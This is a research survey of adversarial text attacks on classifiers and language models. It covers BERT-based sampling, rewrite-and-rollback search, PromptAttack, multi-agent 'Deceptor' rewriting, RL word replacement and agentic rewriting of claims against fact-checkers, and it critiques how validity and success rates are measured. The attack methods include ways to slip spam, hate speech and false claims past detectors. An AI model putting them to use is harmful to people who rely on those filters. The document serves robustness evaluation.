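The share of reviews that kept the original sentiment rose from 0.12 to 0.68, mostly because the reviews became readable. Most of the early outputs were too garbled to have any sentiment, and few had the opposite one. In the final version, almost a third were still too garbled. Label smoothing, which was meant to prevent reversals of sentiment, left their share about the same.

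On the test set, the final generator lowered the accuracy of an LSTM classifier from 96.8% to 77.1% at a medium setting, a success rate of roughly 20%. The team deliberately kept all the attacks this weak so that people could understand the outputs. Excluding training time, the generator took 0.03 seconds per review, compared with 0.3 seconds for HotFlip, a white-box attack that replaces words, and 1 second for TextFooler. The examples transferred poorly to a BERT classifier, which still labelled 92.6% of them correctly, down from 97.0% on the originals.

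Online workers then judged 50 successful examples from each attack at each of two strengths. They rated TextFooler's reviews as the most natural and the closest to the originals, but the generator's reviews kept their sentiment most often. In one of the generator's reviews, the word "avoid" in a warning about a company became "canceling", which makes little sense there. The review still complained of "plenty of headaches", so the victim classifier's new label of "positive" was wrong.

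The copying step explains part of this result. A generator that can rewrite only a few chosen positions is close to a word-level attack, and it has fewer chances to spoil the review than one that writes every word.

### Sampling new sentences from BERT

Another team, Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni (2020), in *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling*, allowed far larger changes. Their RewritingSampler starts with the original text and repeats these steps:

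1. It hides the word at a random position.
2. BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap.
3. The sampler multiplies each probability by a weight that depends on how similar the whole text would be to the original with that word in place.
4. It draws a word at random from the resulting distribution and puts it in the gap.

After many rounds, little of the original wording may be left. The weight in step 3 is

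weight = exp(−κ × max(0, σ − similarity))

where the similarity is the cosine between the summed word vectors of the two texts. With κ at 1,000 and σ at 0.98, a word that keeps the similarity at 0.98 or above has a weight of 1. At 0.978 the weight is exp(−2), or 0.14, and at 0.97 it is practically zero. If none of the texts fools the classifier, a second round lowers σ to 0.95.

The sampler chooses words without using the victim classifier. It generates up to 100 versions of each news story, and the attacker checks whether the victim mislabels any of them. To make mislabelling more likely, Xu and colleagues trained the gap-filling BERT model on texts from every class except the correct one, so the new words in a sports story come from a model trained on business, technology and world news. This strengthens the attack, but it also makes the text's correct label more likely to change.

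An altered text counted as a success only if it passed a similarity threshold and its perplexity was at most a set multiple of the original's. The table gives success rates against BERT classifiers, calculated from the published accuracies before and after the attack. The strict limits allow up to twice the original perplexity, while the loose limits allow up to five times and use a lower similarity threshold.

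| Texts | TextFooler, strict | Sampler, strict | TextFooler, loose | Sampler, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 30% | 29% | 55% | 69% |
| Long film reviews | 71% | 76% | 83% | 84% |
| Yelp reviews | 49% | 76% | 79% | 83% |
| SNLI | 12% | 46% | 45% | 54% |
| MultiNLI | 24% | 57% | 57% | 72% |

No people rated the texts, and the similarity measure ignores word order, which is a serious flaw. It uses a sum of word vectors, so "the Eagles beat the Browns" and "the Browns beat the Eagles" count as identical. The sampler may also move names around, provided each still appears at least once. In one published example, a report of an Eagles win becomes a confused text in which a team "routs the Eagles".

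That story is still about sport, so the victim was wrong to label it world news. Other examples are less convincing. When "toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive" became a "software maker", the victim's label changed from business to technology, which is reasonable. A review saying a film's ideas "won't fly with most intelligent viewers" became one about "this rather intelligent movie", and the label changed from negative to positive.

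Under the strict limits, the sampler's largest advantages over TextFooler are on the two inference datasets, where changing a fact is most likely to change the correct label. In topic classification, the label often stays correct after such a change. Without human labels, we can't tell how much of the sampler's advantage comes from real classifier errors.

### Rewriting, then undoing

The sampler's successor keeps the random rewriting but judges each change by its result. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021), in *R&R*, short for "rewrite and rollback", hide three neighbouring words at a time and fill the gap with two, three or four new ones. The program then scores the whole text:

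score = 5 × min(1 − r, 0) + 20 × min(s − 0.95, 0) + 2 × min(m, 0)

Here r is the perplexity of the new text divided by that of the original, s is the cosine similarity between their sentence vectors, and m is the log probability of the strongest wrong label minus that of the correct one. The r term is zero once the new text is as predictable as the original, the s term once the similarity is at least 0.95, and the m term once the victim misclassifies the text. The highest possible score is therefore zero, and raising m further after the text is misclassified does not improve the score.

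A rewrite that raises the score is always accepted. One that lowers it is accepted with probability

exp(new score − old score)

If a rewrite lowers the similarity from 0.95 to 0.90 and changes nothing else, the score drops by 20 × 0.05 = 1, and the program accepts the rewrite with probability exp(−1), or 0.37. If the same rewrite also moves the victim from 70% confidence in the correct label to an even split between two labels, the last term rises by 1.7. This more than offsets the drop, so the program always accepts the rewrite.

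Accepting some bad changes lets the search find edits that fool the victim classifier only in combination. A greedy version, which accepted only improvements, succeeded less often because it got stuck at texts that no single change could improve.

Random rewriting also makes many changes that don't help fool the victim. Every ten steps, the program takes each text that the victim already misclassifies and lists the smallest set of insertions, deletions and replacements that would restore the original. It applies each of these edits unless that would restore the correct prediction. This rollback makes the text more similar to the original while still fooling the victim. Undoing an edit can break the grammar, but later rewriting can repair it. This is probably why repeated rollback worked better than a single rollback at the end, which worked better than none.

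The table compares R&R with CLARE, an attack that uses a language model to fill one gap at a time. Both attacks target a BERT classifier, and only texts with a similarity above 0.95 count. For the label ratings, two online workers scored each of 100 altered texts 1 if it belonged to the original class, 0.5 if they were unsure and 0 if it did not.

| Task | CLARE, success rate | R&R, success rate | CLARE, label rating | R&R, label rating |
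|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 28.8% | 54.1% | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Film-review sentiment | 48.4% | 63.4% | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Question types | 2.5% | 10.8% | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Hate speech | 31.0% | 55.3% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Fake news | 48.9% | 57.0% | not rated | not rated |

Multiplying success rates by label ratings gives a valid success rate of about 54% for news topics and film reviews and 42% for hate speech. These estimates are rough because a rating of 0.76 is an average that includes unsure answers, not the share of texts that kept their label. The workers also saw the original class and only had to agree or disagree, which may have encouraged them to agree.

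On a five-point scale, the workers rated R&R's rewrites 3.5 to 4.1 for similarity to the originals and 3.1 to 3.9 for fluency. R&R scored higher than both CLARE and TextFooler on these measures for every task except hate speech. Xu and colleagues suggest that the automatic scores work badly on noisy text from Twitter.

R&R's validity is much better documented than the sampler's, but its published examples differ from the originals by only a few words. In one, changing "your rock" to "the rock" in an insult makes the victim classifier label it harmless. The paper classes R&R as a word-level attack. R&R keeps much of the original sentence by design, as the grey-box generator does by copying.

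The attack also requires the victim classifier to return its probabilities. It runs up to 200 rewriting steps on 50 copies of each text, so it could need to score 10,000 texts, not counting rollbacks. Attacking a short film review took 15.8 seconds on average, compared with 0.45 seconds for TextFooler.

### Large language models as attackers

Since 2023, attackers have been able to ask a large language model for the new wording. The narrowest version asks only for synonyms and keeps the rest of the sentence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, rank the words of a review by how much the victim classifier's confidence falls when each is hidden, then have ChatGLM-Pro suggest up to 15 replacements for the most important ones. They leave names and pronouns unchanged. The attack, which needs the victim's confidence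 scores, succeeded against BERT on 25.5% of short film reviews, 53.7% of long ones and 42.3% of Yelp reviews.

Two people labelled the altered reviews, and their answers matched the original label 89.1% of the time, close to the 90.2% for unaltered reviews. For reviews altered by TextFooler under the same constraints, the match was 78.3%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 46 texts read by both people, so they could easily be off by several points. GPT-4's preferences among the attacks agreed with those of the two people, but it judged only grammar, meaning and how easy the changes were to detect, so this agreement is not evidence that it can judge labels.

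*An LLM can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduced PromptAttack, in which the victim language model writes the adversarial text itself. The model receives a text with its correct label and an instruction to rewrite it so that the meaning stays the same but the model would misclassify it. The instruction also specifies one of nine kinds of change. Three affect characters, three affect words, and three affect the sentence: adding a random user name, paraphrasing, or changing the syntax. The strongest version of the attack tries several kinds of change and keeps one that works. It needs only a few queries and no confidence scores.

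Against GPT-3.5, PromptAttack succeeded on 75.2% of short film reviews and 39.6% of question pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Examples from *Adversarial GLUE*, made against older models, succeeded on 33.0% and 14.8% respectively. An automatic filter rejected rewrites that changed too many words or had too low a BERTScore.

Some of the changes clearly don't alter a review's sentiment, such as adding "@kjdjq2" at the end. The paper's most striking finding is that the emoji ":)" can fool GPT-3.5. This is harder to interpret because a smile after a complaint may signal irony or good humour, so it isn't neutral in a test of sentiment.

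In 2025, *From Insight to Exploit* ran PromptAttack against two stronger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, with the filter switched off. The attack succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts in any of five tests. These tests used spam, abuse and false political claims instead of film reviews and question pairs, so the drop in success rate can't be attributed to the models alone.

### Several models working together

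The same paper introduces two attacks that use feedback. In Dynamic Deceptor, one language model explains why the victim assigned its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text and a fourth scores the rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. One model can fill all four roles. If the victim still gives the correct label, or the similarity is too low, the process repeats, for up to eight rounds. Static Deceptor omits the explanation and the tailored instructions. Both attacks use only the label that the victim outputs.

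The table gives success rates when the victim and the attacker are the same model.

| Texts | GPT-4o, Dynamic | GPT-4o, Static | Llama-3-70B, Dynamic | Llama-3-70B, Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Severely toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
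| False political claims | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

The only check on validity was the similarity score, which a language model assigned. The published examples suggest that this check often failed. In one, the original tweet rates someone's looks out of ten and refers to the person with an insult. The second model's instructions for the attack asked for a respectful version, and the rewritten tweet says "this person" instead. In another, a toxic comment full of swearing became a firm but clean complaint about someone's edits to Wikipedia. Because the rewrites removed the insult and the swearing, a victim classifier that labels them inoffensive is arguably correct.

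The paper acknowledges such "neutralizing effects", which undermine its highest success rates. As with CAT-Gen, changed labels could also explain why the hate-speech examples fooled a separate classifier 100% of the time.

Rewrites of false claims have a similar problem. One changed the claim that a congressman was "responsible for" a loan guarantee to say that he "supported" it, which could be true even though the original was false. The spam results are more credible. In one example, a message urging the reader to call a number became a polite notice about billing changes with the same number. The meaning is different, but most people would still call it spam. However, many of Static Deceptor's successful rewrites against Llama were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them, and Llama still scored them as similar.

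*From Insight to Exploit* prefers a language model's judgement to older similarity measures, with some justification. When one sentence called a project a complete success and another called it a complete failure, a widely used sentence encoder gave the pair a similarity of 0.82, while GPT-4o gave it 1 out of 10. But recognising a reversal is easier than noticing that a paraphrase has lost its insult. For Llama's hate-speech examples, the encoder's average similarity was only 0.10, while Llama's own scores averaged 7.7 out of 10. A similarity score also doesn't measure whether the new text is still hateful, which is what matters here.

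### Rewriting claims for fact-checking systems

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, attacked systems that look for evidence about a political claim and then label it true or false. Their attack uses a language model to propose rewrites, with only the true-or-false verdict as feedback and a limit of ten queries per claim. They report that TREPAT, an earlier attack by Przybyła and colleagues on misinformation detectors, also used a language model this way but needed the target system's scores.

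One GPT-4o agent rewrites the claim. After a failed attempt, a second GPT-4o agent revises the first agent's instructions, using either the latest attempt or the whole history. The table shows results on 500 claims, with and without the second agent. The last column shows results when GPT-4o simplified the successful rewrites before they reached the system.

| System | Accuracy before the attack | Rewriting agent alone | Both agents, full history | After simplification |
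|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Sonar | 86.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% | 10.4% |
| ICL (Qwen2-VL-72B) | 71.2% | 20.1% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
| Verifact (GPT-4o-mini) | 82.4% | 35.9% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 58.3% |

Most of the success came from rewriting, and learning from failures added 2 to 10 points. Attacks that replaced words or characters succeeded on at most 3.9% of claims against the three modern systems. Those attacks were at a disadvantage because they need confidence scores, so they had to work on a substitute classifier and transfer their examples.

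The 97% for ClaimBuster, an older system that matches keywords, is mostly due to its failure to find evidence. It often returned a response that it did not have enough information about a reworded claim, which Bethany and colleagues counted as an error. For the other systems, ten attempts may produce some successes by chance, since a system that searches the web again each time can change its verdict even if the claim stays the same.

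A rewrite had to pass more checks here than in the attacks described above. Two automatic similarity scores had to exceed a threshold, GPT-4o had to classify the core assertion as unchanged, and a smaller model had to classify the text as coherent. Three people helped set the thresholds by judging 200 pairs of claims, but they agreed only moderately well on whether two claims meant the same. These pairs were not outputs of the attack, and nobody checked the successful rewrites by hand.

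The rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, harder to read, and contained more words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". About 85% of the claims in the collection are false, and hedging a false claim can make it true. For example, it can be true that a politician "reportedly" did something he did not do. If GPT-4o treats the hedge as a matter of style, both the agent that adds it and the check that should catch it will miss the change in meaning. The other two similarity scores come from different models, but adding a single "might" barely changes them.

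In the simplification test, success rates against the modern systems fell by about half or more, which suggests that complicated wording confuses them. But the test is inconclusive because the simplifier was also instructed to remove ambiguous qualifiers, so it may have turned some hedged claims back into the original false ones.

### Learning which words to replace

Reinforcement learning offers a way to train an attacker without the victim's gradients. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, train a small part of a BERT network to propose replacement tokens, using the reward

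reward = α × (fall in the victim's confidence in the correct label) + (1 − α) × similarity to the original

During the attack, the program finds the three tokens whose removal most reduces the victim model's confidence and tries up to 40 replacements for each. The attack is therefore word-level, although it modifies the hypothesis in the same inference tasks as the BERT sampler.

The attack targeted BERT classifiers that returned their probabilities. It lowered their accuracy to 2.0% on SNLI and to 0.9% and 0.8% on two MultiNLI test sets, with an average of 13 to 16 queries per example, excluding those made during training. The same search with an untrained BERT lowered accuracy to 5.7%, 3.0% and 2.1%, so most of the drop came from the search itself.

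Chen and colleagues set α to 1 in these experiments, so similarity had no weight in the reward. Only the three-token limit protected the meaning, and SNLI hypotheses average about eight tokens. One published example is harmless because it only replaces the full stop after "people" with a "g". But a search that can replace "man" with "woman" can change an inference label with a single token. The average similarity to the originals was 0.65 to 0.73, well below the 0.95 minimum in R&R, and nobody checked the labels.

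## Success rates and validity compared

The success rates reported for RL-ATTACK and R&R measure different things, as do most pairs of rates from different papers. RL-ATTACK has a far higher rate, but it was allowed any change of up to three tokens, while R&R had to keep each text very similar to the original.

### What a success rate depends on

SCPN's reported success rate on film reviews was 42% in the original experiment and 53% to 65% in a later one, although the later experiment attacked better classifiers. The experiments used different denominators, which explains some of the gap. The rest could come from the classifiers, the settings or the choice of reviews.

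An attacker who sees gradients or confidence scores will find more errors than one who sees only labels, and an attacker who can make more queries will also find more. Morris and colleagues compared two ways of searching for word replacements on 1,000 short film reviews, with the same constraints on both. A greedy search succeeded on 91.1% with an average of 77 queries. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines its best attempts, succeeded on 95.0% but needed an average of 3,226 queries.

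Papers also define success differently. Wallace and colleagues required a question-answering model to return exactly the attacker's answer, while SPARTA needed only a 5% drop in the match between the marked area and the correct one. Even for classifiers, the rate depends on how researchers count several attempts on one input. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, define a rate for each way of counting:

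- sample-level rate = inputs with at least one successful version ÷ all inputs
- candidate-level rate = successful versions ÷ all versions

Suppose an attack generates five versions of each of ten reviews, and for six of the reviews exactly one version fools the classifier. The sample-level success rate is 60% (6 of 10 reviews), and the candidate-level rate is 12% (6 of 50 versions). StyleAdv's success rates of 91% to 96% on film reviews, with up to 50 queries per text, are sample-level rates.

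Other results, such as the near-zero accuracy reported for CAT-Gen's victim, cover only the successful examples.

The choice of victim model matters less when the models are similar. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, used a word-level and a character-level attack against three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On 285 multiple-choice questions, the accuracy losses of the attacked model and the other two were usually within about 5 points of each other. But when the search accepted only edits that fooled one chosen model and not the others, it could selectively lower that model's score. Researchers who build a set of adversarial examples can therefore influence which model looks weakest, even unintentionally.

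### Four constraints on an altered text

Morris and colleagues tried to make attacks comparable by listing four constraints that an altered text might have to meet.

- **Semantics:** the text keeps its meaning. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
- **Grammaticality:** the change adds no grammatical errors, such as "Shall I compares thee".
- **Overlap:** the text shares most of its characters or words with the original. Heavy misspelling breaks this one.
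- **Non-suspicion:** a reader would not suspect that anyone had altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but would make a reader of Shakespeare suspicious.

The constraints that apply depend on the attacker's purpose. A plagiarist trying to fool a plagiarism checker needs good grammar. People who download an illegal copy of a book know that someone has altered the file and don't mind, so non-suspicion is irrelevant in that case.

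The four constraints do not include label preservation. Morris and colleagues treat the semantics constraint as the usual way to protect the correct label, and for most tasks a text that keeps its meaning will keep its label. But the constraint is stricter than necessary, since attacks such as CAT-Gen deliberately change the meaning while aiming to keep the label. It is also easy to assume that an attack meets the constraint. Morris and colleagues classify SCPN and Zhao and colleagues' vector search as paraphrasing attacks, which preserve meaning "by definition", yet in Qi and colleagues' later test, most of the successful adversarial film reviews these attacks produced did not even keep the original sentiment.

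### One attack under stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues tested how well TextFooler, a strong attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms, met its own constraints. They asked people whether each change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28. In half of them, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original. People shown a mix of real and altered short film reviews could tell which was which 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

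The researchers then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints. They used human ratings to set new similarity thresholds, raising the minimum between the vectors of a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9 and setting the minimum between the vectors of the original and altered texts to 0.98. They also rejected any change that added a grammatical error.

| Texts | Success, original constraints | Success, strict constraints | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict |
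|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

Success fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset, mostly because of the word-vector threshold. Removing that threshold while keeping the other two constraints raised success to between 53% and 87%. Removing only the grammar check raised it by less than 2 percentage points.

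These figures show how rarely TextFooler can fool BERT when it must keep the meaning almost unchanged. They don't show that more than 70% of its original successes were invalid, because a threshold of 0.9 rejects many harmless replacements along with the harmful ones and leaves the search with few words to try.

It also showed that the advantage the TextFooler paper had reported over an older attack, based on a genetic algorithm, came from looser constraints rather than a better search. When both attacks used the same constraints, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, both with TextFooler's loose limits and with strict ones (12.0% against 10.6% with the strict limits).

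### What the automatic measures miss

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most attacks rely on automatic measures. They use similarity between sentence vectors as a proxy for the semantics constraint, BLEU for overlap, and perplexity for grammaticality and non-suspicion. None of these measures takes the correct label into account.

Each measure suits a different kind of attack. Vector similarity suits paraphrases, which should keep the meaning of the whole text. Morris and colleagues report that similarity scores match human judgments better than BLEU does. Scores from the encoder in TextFooler have a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings on a standard set of sentence pairs. But those are ordinary pairs, whereas an attack searches for texts that score well and change the classifier's answer. Some of the texts it finds will score well even though their meaning has changed.

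A change of topic shows how BLEU can prefer the wrong text. Take the invented review "The knife is sharp and I love it" and two altered versions:

- "The phone is fast and I love it" keeps six of the eight words and three of the seven neighbouring pairs.
- "The knife is sharp and I hate it" keeps seven of the eight words and five of the seven pairs.

BLEU therefore gives the second version a higher score for closeness to the original, although only the first keeps the original's label. Vector similarity is likely to have the same problem, since opposites such as "love" and "hate" often have similar vectors. A minimum similarity of 0.98 would reject most changes of topic, whether or not the opinion stayed the same. Perplexity can't distinguish the two versions either, since both are fluent.

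A harmless added sentence and a harmful one can get almost the same similarity score. Jia and Liang's harmless sentence about Tadakatsu's move shares most of its words with a sentence about Tesla's move that could contradict the passage, so BLEU and vector similarity will hardly distinguish the two. Either sentence also changes the score less when the passage is longer.

Perplexity depends on length in the same way. Suppose a language model's average loss is 3 per word on ordinary text and 9 on a ten-word string of gibberish. Adding the string to a 100-word passage raises the average loss to (300 + 90) ÷ 110, or about 3.5, and the perplexity from 20 to 35. Adding it to a ten-word review raises the average loss to 6 and the perplexity to 403. A filter might accept the first text and reject the second, although the gibberish doesn't change the correct label of either. The same filter would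 probably accept a review with a fluent insult added, even if the insult left the correct label in doubt.

### Eight attacks on the same models

To compare attacks fairly, researchers must use the same victims, texts and judges. Wang and colleagues did this for eight automatic attacks when they built *Adversarial GLUE*, attacking BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa networks on five tasks. Five of the attacks change words. The other three rewrite a sentence: SCPN, the root-vector form of T3, and AdvFever, a set of 23 hand-written rephrasing rules. In the paper that introduced T3, it added a new sentence. Here it edits the original, so its results don't carry over to added sentences.

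The table shows the average success rates against the three models before and after curation, which was a series of filters that ended with human annotators. SST-2 is a set of short film reviews, and TextBugger is an attack that misspells important words.

| Attack | SST-2, before | SST-2, after | MultiNLI, before | MultiNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | 97.69% | 10.45% | 91.23% | 3.41% |
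| SCPN | 65.37% | 6.88% | 87.73% | 6.75% |
| TextFooler | 95.38% | 8.97% | 61.50% | 1.55% |
| TextBugger | 88.08% | 8.85% | 69.35% | 8.94% |

An attack's rank before curation is a poor predictor of its rank afterwards. On MultiNLI, T3 had a higher raw success rate than SCPN, the other sentence-level attack, but SCPN's curated rate was twice T3's. Of the five tasks, T3 had the highest raw rate on four, while TextBugger had the highest curated rate on three. Misspelled texts probably did so well with the annotators because readers can mentally correct "hu ge" to "huge".

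AdvFever, which uses fixed rules, succeeded on less than 7% of the texts in every task, even before curation. Its rules were written to preserve meaning but did not always produce readable text. One rule turned a remark that a video game is probably more fun than the film into a garbled sentence that begins "There exists a lot more fun".

### Where the other 90% went

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that around 90% of the examples either change the meaning or mislead human annotators. Their own appendix does not support this. An example had to pass four filters:

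1. It had to fool the other two models as well as the one it was made for.
2. A word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words. For sentence-level attacks, the researchers kept the examples with the highest BERTScore.
3. At least four of five annotators had to choose the same label.
4. That label had to be the original one.

Only the last two filters involve people. The appendix breaks down the removed examples for the five word-level attacks, but not for T3 or SCPN. The table gives the share of all successful examples that each filter removed.

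| Reason for removal | SST-2, mean of five attacks | SST-2, TextFooler | MultiNLI, mean of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not fool the other models | 61.5% | 63.6% | 41.4% |
| Changed too many words | 16.0% | 11.1% | 39.4% |
| Annotators did not agree | 8.1% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| Annotators agreed on another label | 3.9% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Kept | 10.4% | 9.4% | 5.6% |

On film reviews, the human filters removed 12% of the examples and the automatic filters removed 78%. No annotator saw the examples that fooled BERT but not RoBERTa, some of which may be valid.

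The examples that reached the annotators give a better measure of validity. On the film reviews in SST-2, annotators accepted 47% of these examples, agreed on a different label for 18% and failed to agree on 36%. On MultiNLI, the figures were 29%, 26% and 45%. These results are still bad for the attacks, but the share of invalid film reviews is far below 90%.

Even these shares probably understate the validity of the original pool. If an edit really changes the label, any good model will change its answer, so the example will pass the transfer filter. The filter therefore sends a higher proportion of changed labels to the annotators. The agreement rule is also demanding. On unaltered MultiNLI pairs, a qualified annotator gave the correct label 80.4% of the time. If annotators' mistakes were independent, the chance that at least four of five would be right is

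0.804⁵ + 5 × 0.804⁴ × 0.196 = 0.75

so about a quarter of the unaltered pairs would fail too. On unaltered film reviews, where annotators were right 89.2% of the time, the same calculation gives a loss of only 9%.

The annotators' disagreement shows that many of the altered texts were unclear. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. On film reviews, kappa was 0.74 for unaltered texts, 0.50 for TextBugger, 0.29 for SCPN and 0.23 for T3.

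Some invalid examples also remained in the finished benchmark. In one task, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The first question in one pair asked whether someone could learn martial arts at 26, and the second asked the same about 24, so the label was "not equivalent". A syntactic attack rewrote the first question as "You can learn MMA at 24?" Both questions now ask about age 24, so a model that labels them equivalent is right. The paper shows this pair as an example from the benchmark.

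### Human labels for word-level attacks

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* is the best reference point for word-level attacks, because its participants judged successful examples that had not passed through a transfer filter. In the study, 378 people read a mix of unaltered film and Yelp reviews and reviews altered by nine attacks. They correctly labelled 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the originals.

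The estimated share of invalid texts depends on what made them invalid. If every invalid review had reversed its sentiment, readers would match the original label only by mistake, and 22% of the altered reviews would have to be invalid to produce the 71.9% accuracy. If every invalid review were too muddled to judge, readers would guess the label correctly half the time, and 44% would have to be invalid. The actual share is probably between these two figures.

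Readers correctly identified the sentiment of 86% of the reviews altered by TextFooler, which is not significantly below the figure for the original reviews. They did so for only 55% of those altered by BAE and CLARE, two attacks that use a language model to fill gaps. These attacks choose words that fit the context, so they can replace "wonderful" with "terrible", which fits most of the same contexts but reverses the sentiment.

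TextFooler's 86% is hard to reconcile with *Adversarial GLUE*, where annotators accepted about 37% of the TextFooler examples that reached them. The four-out-of-five rule explains little of the gap, because about 85% of the examples would have passed if each annotator had been right 86% of the time. The transfer filter may account for some of the rest, and the two studies also used different texts and settings.

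*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* found that the number of changed words had no detectable effect on validity. This casts doubt on the 15% limit on changed words in *Adversarial GLUE*, which removed 39% of the MultiNLI examples. Changing a single word can reverse a text's meaning, while changing many may leave its label the same. But readers were more suspicious of reviews with more changed words. Overall, they thought a computer had altered 60% of the adversarial reviews and 21% of the originals.

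An automatic grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, but people who saw both versions reported that the attack had added errors to 40.6%. People were also reported to see more grammatical errors in texts they took for originals, but this result may come from a mistake in coding the answers. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, correcting the mistake removes the result. The same mistake would explain why CLARE had the most errors by this count but the fewest added errors when people compared the two versions.

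### Distractors and syntactic changes

*Adversarial GLUE* also adds tautologies, such as "and true is true", and random web addresses and user names to its examples. Wang and colleagues regarded these additions as valid "by definition" and did not curate them. This assumption is mostly sound for inference and sentiment, and Naik and colleagues' human check supports it for tautologies. The benchmark leaves these additions out of the task with paired questions, because adding text to one question could change whether the two mean the same thing.

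All six standard models scored 8 to 21 percentage points lower on distractors than on syntactic changes. BERT's accuracy was 24.2% on distractors and 44.9% on syntactic changes. DeBERTa, the strongest model overall, scored 47.2% and 57.4%.

This doesn't show that distractors fool a model more often when tried on new texts. In Ribeiro and colleagues' test, adding a random web address or user name changed only about a tenth of BERT's predictions. The low scores in *Adversarial GLUE* are therefore plausible only if most of its distractor examples had already fooled some model. The syntactic examples had also fooled three models before being used for testing. A score on either set mainly measures how often examples that fooled earlier models also fool another one. The two averages also cover different tasks, since only the syntactic one includes paired questions.

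Preselection also explains why BERT scored below random guessing on every task. The benchmark consists largely of texts chosen because they had fooled BERT.

### Newer models on the benchmark

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 576 examples from *Adversarial GLUE*, without special training on its tasks. The table shows the accuracy of four of these models, all since superseded, next to DeBERTa's 2021 accuracy. RTE is another entailment test, QNLI requires the model to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP contains the paired questions.

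| Model | SST-2 | MultiNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 57.9 | 58.4 | 79.0 | 57.9 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 50.4 | 90.1 | 77.0 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.6 | 77.7 | 87.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Grok 3 | 79.7 | 53.7 | 90.1 | 75.0 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 63.5 | 74.4 | 91.4 | 79.1 | 75.6 |

The newer models did better on most tasks, but DeBERTa was tested on a different, hidden set of examples. The newer models' 576 examples apparently come from the part of the benchmark that its makers published in 2021, so those models may have been trained on them. Only about 150 of the examples are film reviews, so each SST-2 score could easily be off by 7 or 8 points.

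The low MultiNLI scores of GPT-4o and Grok 3 may be due more to the instructions than to the attacks. The models had to answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether the premise entails the hypothesis. For a neutral pair, the expected answer was "maybe", but the literal answer is "no".

Some smaller models scored far below chance. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got 0% on both SST-2 and RTE. To get every review wrong, a model would have to distinguish positive from negative reviews perfectly, so the scoring program more likely failed to find a usable answer in its replies. The same model got only 39% right on reviews altered only by misspellings and extra spaces, which also supports this explanation. Deniz and colleagues instead conclude that the reasoning data made the model less robust.

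They also tested style changes without an adversarial search. An automatic system had rewritten film reviews in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, romantic poetry or tweets, much as StyleAdv does. GPT-4o labelled 81% to 90% of them correctly, depending on the style. Some of its errors must be due to rewriting that changed the correct label. In one Shakespearean version, "a refreshingly serious look at young women" became "a soberly sad look on young women", which is no longer clearly praise.

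### Label checks on 2026 models

In October 2026, Lan and colleagues ran older attacks on decision models, a new kind of system that takes an instruction, an input and a set of options and returns a choice, a yes-or-no judgement or a score instead of free text. They used the confidence scores of one such model, Jev, to write 10,093 altered texts for 1,332 inputs, then gave the same texts to five other models. The sentence-level attacks were SCPN, two forms of PromptAttack and added tautologies. The rest changed characters, words or sensor readings.

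An attack counted as a success if any altered version of an input produced an error. For the checked rate, two language models that had not seen the original answer, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also had to give that answer for the altered version.

| Model | All tasks, raw | All tasks, checked | SST-2, raw | SST-2, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7% | 36.6% | 93.9% | 73.5% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% | 77.6% | 38.8% |
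| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% | 70.2% | 34.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% | 64.6% | 16.7% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% | 68.1% | 31.9% |

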